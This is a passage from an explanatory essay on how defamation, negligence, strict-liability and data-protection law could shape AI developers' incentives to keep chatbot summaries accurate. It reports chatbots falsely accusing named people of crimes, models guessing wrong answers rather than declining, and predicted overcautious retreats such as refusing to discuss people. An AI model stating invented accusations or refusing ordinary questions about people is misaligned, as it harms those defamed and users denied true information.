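- On especially sensitive subjects, developers should limit the answers or use more closely controlled methods, such as direct quotation.

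A developer would build only what the list requires. It would probably buy the one-cent check if the list included it, but ignore a better one that came out the following year. Goldman's objection to using industry practice as the measure of care applies here too, unless someone other than the leading companies writes the list.

For public figures, the proposal also conflicts with the constitutional requirement of actual malice. Nina Brown, another law professor, tries to avoid that requirement by instead treating a chatbot as a product whose design is defective if it is likely to generate defamation. Training on data full of falsehoods or failing to test the system might qualify. In a 2024 review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Margot Kaminski calls this "a sort of hack" and is unsure it would survive *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required courts to consider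 the speaker's state of mind before punishing threats. Kaminski thinks the Court left some room for it.

Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) begins with duty, the question of whether a court should hear a negligence claim at all. The paper concerns false information that causes physical injury, not defamation, but it shows how much a developer's duty depends on what a judge compares the AI to. If an AI answer is like a book, the developer owes almost no duty. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against the publisher, as the Free Speech Center recounts. If the answer is like a doctor's or lawyer's advice, the duty is higher. Bambauer also considers comparing an AI system to a wandering, precocious child, which would lead courts to ask how well the developer watches for recurring problems.

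In her introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules may deter too much, too little or both. Defamation law already makes publishers answerable to the people they describe, so the roofing firm would have less trouble establishing a duty than the mushroom eaters. The child comparison still helps define reasonable care, because it favours a developer that monitors its system over one that tests it once and releases it.

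Monitoring also carries legal risk. Henderson and colleagues point out that a company's corrections can become evidence that it knew what its model might say. A developer might therefore prefer not to look for errors. Courts could reduce this disincentive by treating an error log as evidence of care, and counting it against the developer only when the developer recorded a particular falsehood and did nothing about it.

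#### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, so more victims would recover damages and developers would find more checks worth the cost. Unlike negligence, it would also make developers pay for the errors that remain after a reasonable check.

Suppose again that one victim in 100 recovers damages, and that each summary earns the developer 3 cents. Under strict liability, a summary costs the developer 5 cents in damages if unchecked, or 3.5 cents if checked (2.5 cents in damages and 1 cent for the check). Both exceed what the summary earns, so the developer stops writing these summaries. Under negligence, a developer that checks its summaries has met its duty and owes no damages. It keeps 2 cents per summary after paying for the check, so it continues to write them.

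Stopping the summaries is a loss only if readers gain more from them than the harm they do. In this example, each checked summary still does $2.50 of harm, and few people would pay that much for one. But readers sometimes gain far more than the developer earns. A warning about a dishonest roofer can save a family thousands of dollars, and Google earns only a little advertising revenue from showing it.

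Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI would become unprofitable, because they think the law has no obligation to accommodate an untrustworthy system. Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability because it might shut down a promising industry. Both positions depend on many victims suing and winning. If only one victim in 1,000 did, strict liability would not make the developer pay for even the one-cent check, let alone withdraw the product.

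In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh worries about smaller companies, a concern that also applies to negligence. He predicted in 2023 that AI companies might find liability insurance impossible to get, and that OpenAI could cover its own liability while new rivals could not. Some insurers have since moved in that direction. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions are optional, and specialist cover may remain available. In December 2025, two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government advised AI companies to review their media, technology and other policies closely.

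The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software by treating it as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not the damage to reputation that a misreported source may suffer.

#### Conditional protection

If the law exempts faithful summaries that clearly link to their sources, developers have reason to check each accusation against its source and keep the evidence. They also have reason to use retrieval whenever someone asks about a named person, because if the model writes from memory, the developer has no source text to show a court. These design choices would have helped Wolf River, if its account of the cited pages is right.

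The incentive is much stronger in Germany or England than in the United States, where developers can usually defend a faithful summary by showing that they were not negligent. It also has a drawback, because a developer that is safe from liability when it repeats one reputable article has little reason to look for a second. Its system might fetch both the Gazette's story and a statement from the attorney general that no review exists, then summarize only the story. To prevent this, courts could treat contrary evidence that the system had already fetched as if someone had sent it to the developer in a complaint.

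### How far can developers reduce guessing?

Several of these rules would reward a system for declining to answer questions it can't answer correctly. Some leading models do this far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. The firm's November 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra puts it at 59% for that model's maximum setting.

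GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 8, its rate is 60%. If a second model gets 60 right, answers 2 wrongly and declines 38, its rate is 5%. The second model would defame fewer people but leave many more questions unanswered. A low rate also does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

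The test measures what models remember rather than how faithfully they summarize a page, but it is still good evidence that frequent guessing is partly a design choice. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most earlier benchmarks encouraged guessing by rewarding correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. Immunity creates the same incentive, since a correct guess pleases the user and the developer pays nothing for a false accusation. A large enough penalty would make it unprofitable to let models guess about a private person's criminal record, even if developers still let them guess about geography.

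### Unwanted ways to avoid liability

A developer can also reduce its legal risk in ways that don't make summaries more accurate. Some of these responses have already happened, while others are predictions.

ChatGPT has already refused to discuss certain people. In late 2024, users discovered that it stopped with an error when it was about to write any of several names, including David Mayer, the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the American law professor Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had earlier falsely accused Hood of bribery and Turley of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and restored that name. It did not explain the whole list, so the idea that complaints led to the blocks is an inference, though a strong one in Hood's case because he had threatened to sue.

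A name filter is cheap and effective against libel, but it also blocks all true statements about the person and about anyone else with the same name. Volokh's filter would be better because it blocks only a particular accusation. Developers might still choose the name filter if they feared that Volokh's would miss a reworded libel.

Henderson and colleagues predicted a broader retreat, in which systems say only nice things about people or avoid discussing them. That could hide a sexual predator's record from someone who needs to know it. Volokh adds that a system cannot reliably tell public figures from private ones, so developers might soften answers about politicians to avoid negligence suits by private citizens. Unpredictable verdicts would make this worse, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. There is no sign so far of a general refusal to discuss people. Google's AI Overviews were still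 describing Keene in 2026, after he sued.

Disclaimers are the cheapest response, and every major developer already uses them. Suppose a notice reduced the share of victims who recover damages from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The developer would save 4.5 cents a summary and would no longer have a financial reason to buy the one-cent check. Courts can keep disclaimers from replacing checks by giving general warnings little weight. Henderson and colleagues would count a disclaimer only if it made the user understand that the output was untrue, and they contrast ChatGPT's warning with an app store listing that promised "Instant Answers". The lawyers in Bloomberg Government likewise advise that disclaimers alone are not enough, and recommend human review of answers on subjects such as crime.

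A developer could also stop naming its sources, though this is only a prediction. Newspapers' trademark claims depend on the use of their names, as in the Cohere case, so a system that wrote "local media report" would give the Gazette fewer grounds to sue. But the drawbacks would outweigh that benefit. The accusation against the roofing firm would be just as defamatory, the developer could lose the fair report privilege for official documents, and readers would have a harder time checking the claim. Conditional protection would discourage developers from omitting names by requiring a named source.

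Quoting word for word reduces distortion. It may also affect who counts as the speaker, because the Munich court treated ordinary search results with direct quotations differently from AI Overviews, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But long quotations raise the risk of a copyright suit. Henderson and colleagues call this a catch-22, since relying heavily on one source strengthens a Section 230 defence but weakens a defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

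*The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) describes a New York ruling on each approach. Judge Stein dismissed a claim over ChatGPT and Copilot summaries of Center for Investigative Reporting articles because the summaries differed from the originals in style, length and sentence structure. Judge McMahon let the publishers' claim against Cohere continue, partly because one output had copied eight of ten paragraphs from a New Yorker article almost unchanged. Neither judge decided whether summaries are fair use. A developer worried about both kinds of suit could paraphrase most of the article and quote only the accusation. Copying the three words "is reviewing complaints" exactly would have prevented the error without any serious copyright risk.

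### Duties that do not depend on a lawsuit

Regulators can require accuracy without waiting for a victim who can afford a lawyer. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. People can complain to a regulator for free, without proving that they lost money or that anyone at the company was careless. The regulator can order changes and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

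The Austrian campaign group noyb has tested this against OpenAI. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons. The answer included correct details about his home town and family. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had offered to block the information but said it could not correct it.

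Accuracy rights could therefore produce more filters like the one that stopped ChatGPT from writing certain names. These rights would do more good if regulators accepted a correct, sourced answer as a remedy, without requiring the developer to find and rewrite what the model learned in training. Only individuals have these rights, so the roofing firm could not use them, but its owner might if the summary accused the owner by name.

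In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a special status, based on its market power, that lets the regulator impose rules of conduct. In January 2026, the regulator proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and properly attribute the content it does use. The threat of penalties could give Google a reason to provide clear links even if no publisher ever sued.

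An attribution duty would help the Gazette more than the roofer, because Google could comply by putting the newspaper's name and a prominent link beside the words "has sued", and the sentence would still be false. To protect the roofer, the duty would also have to require that the linked article support the statement. It would not cover chatbots from companies without Google's special status unless the authority designated those companies too.
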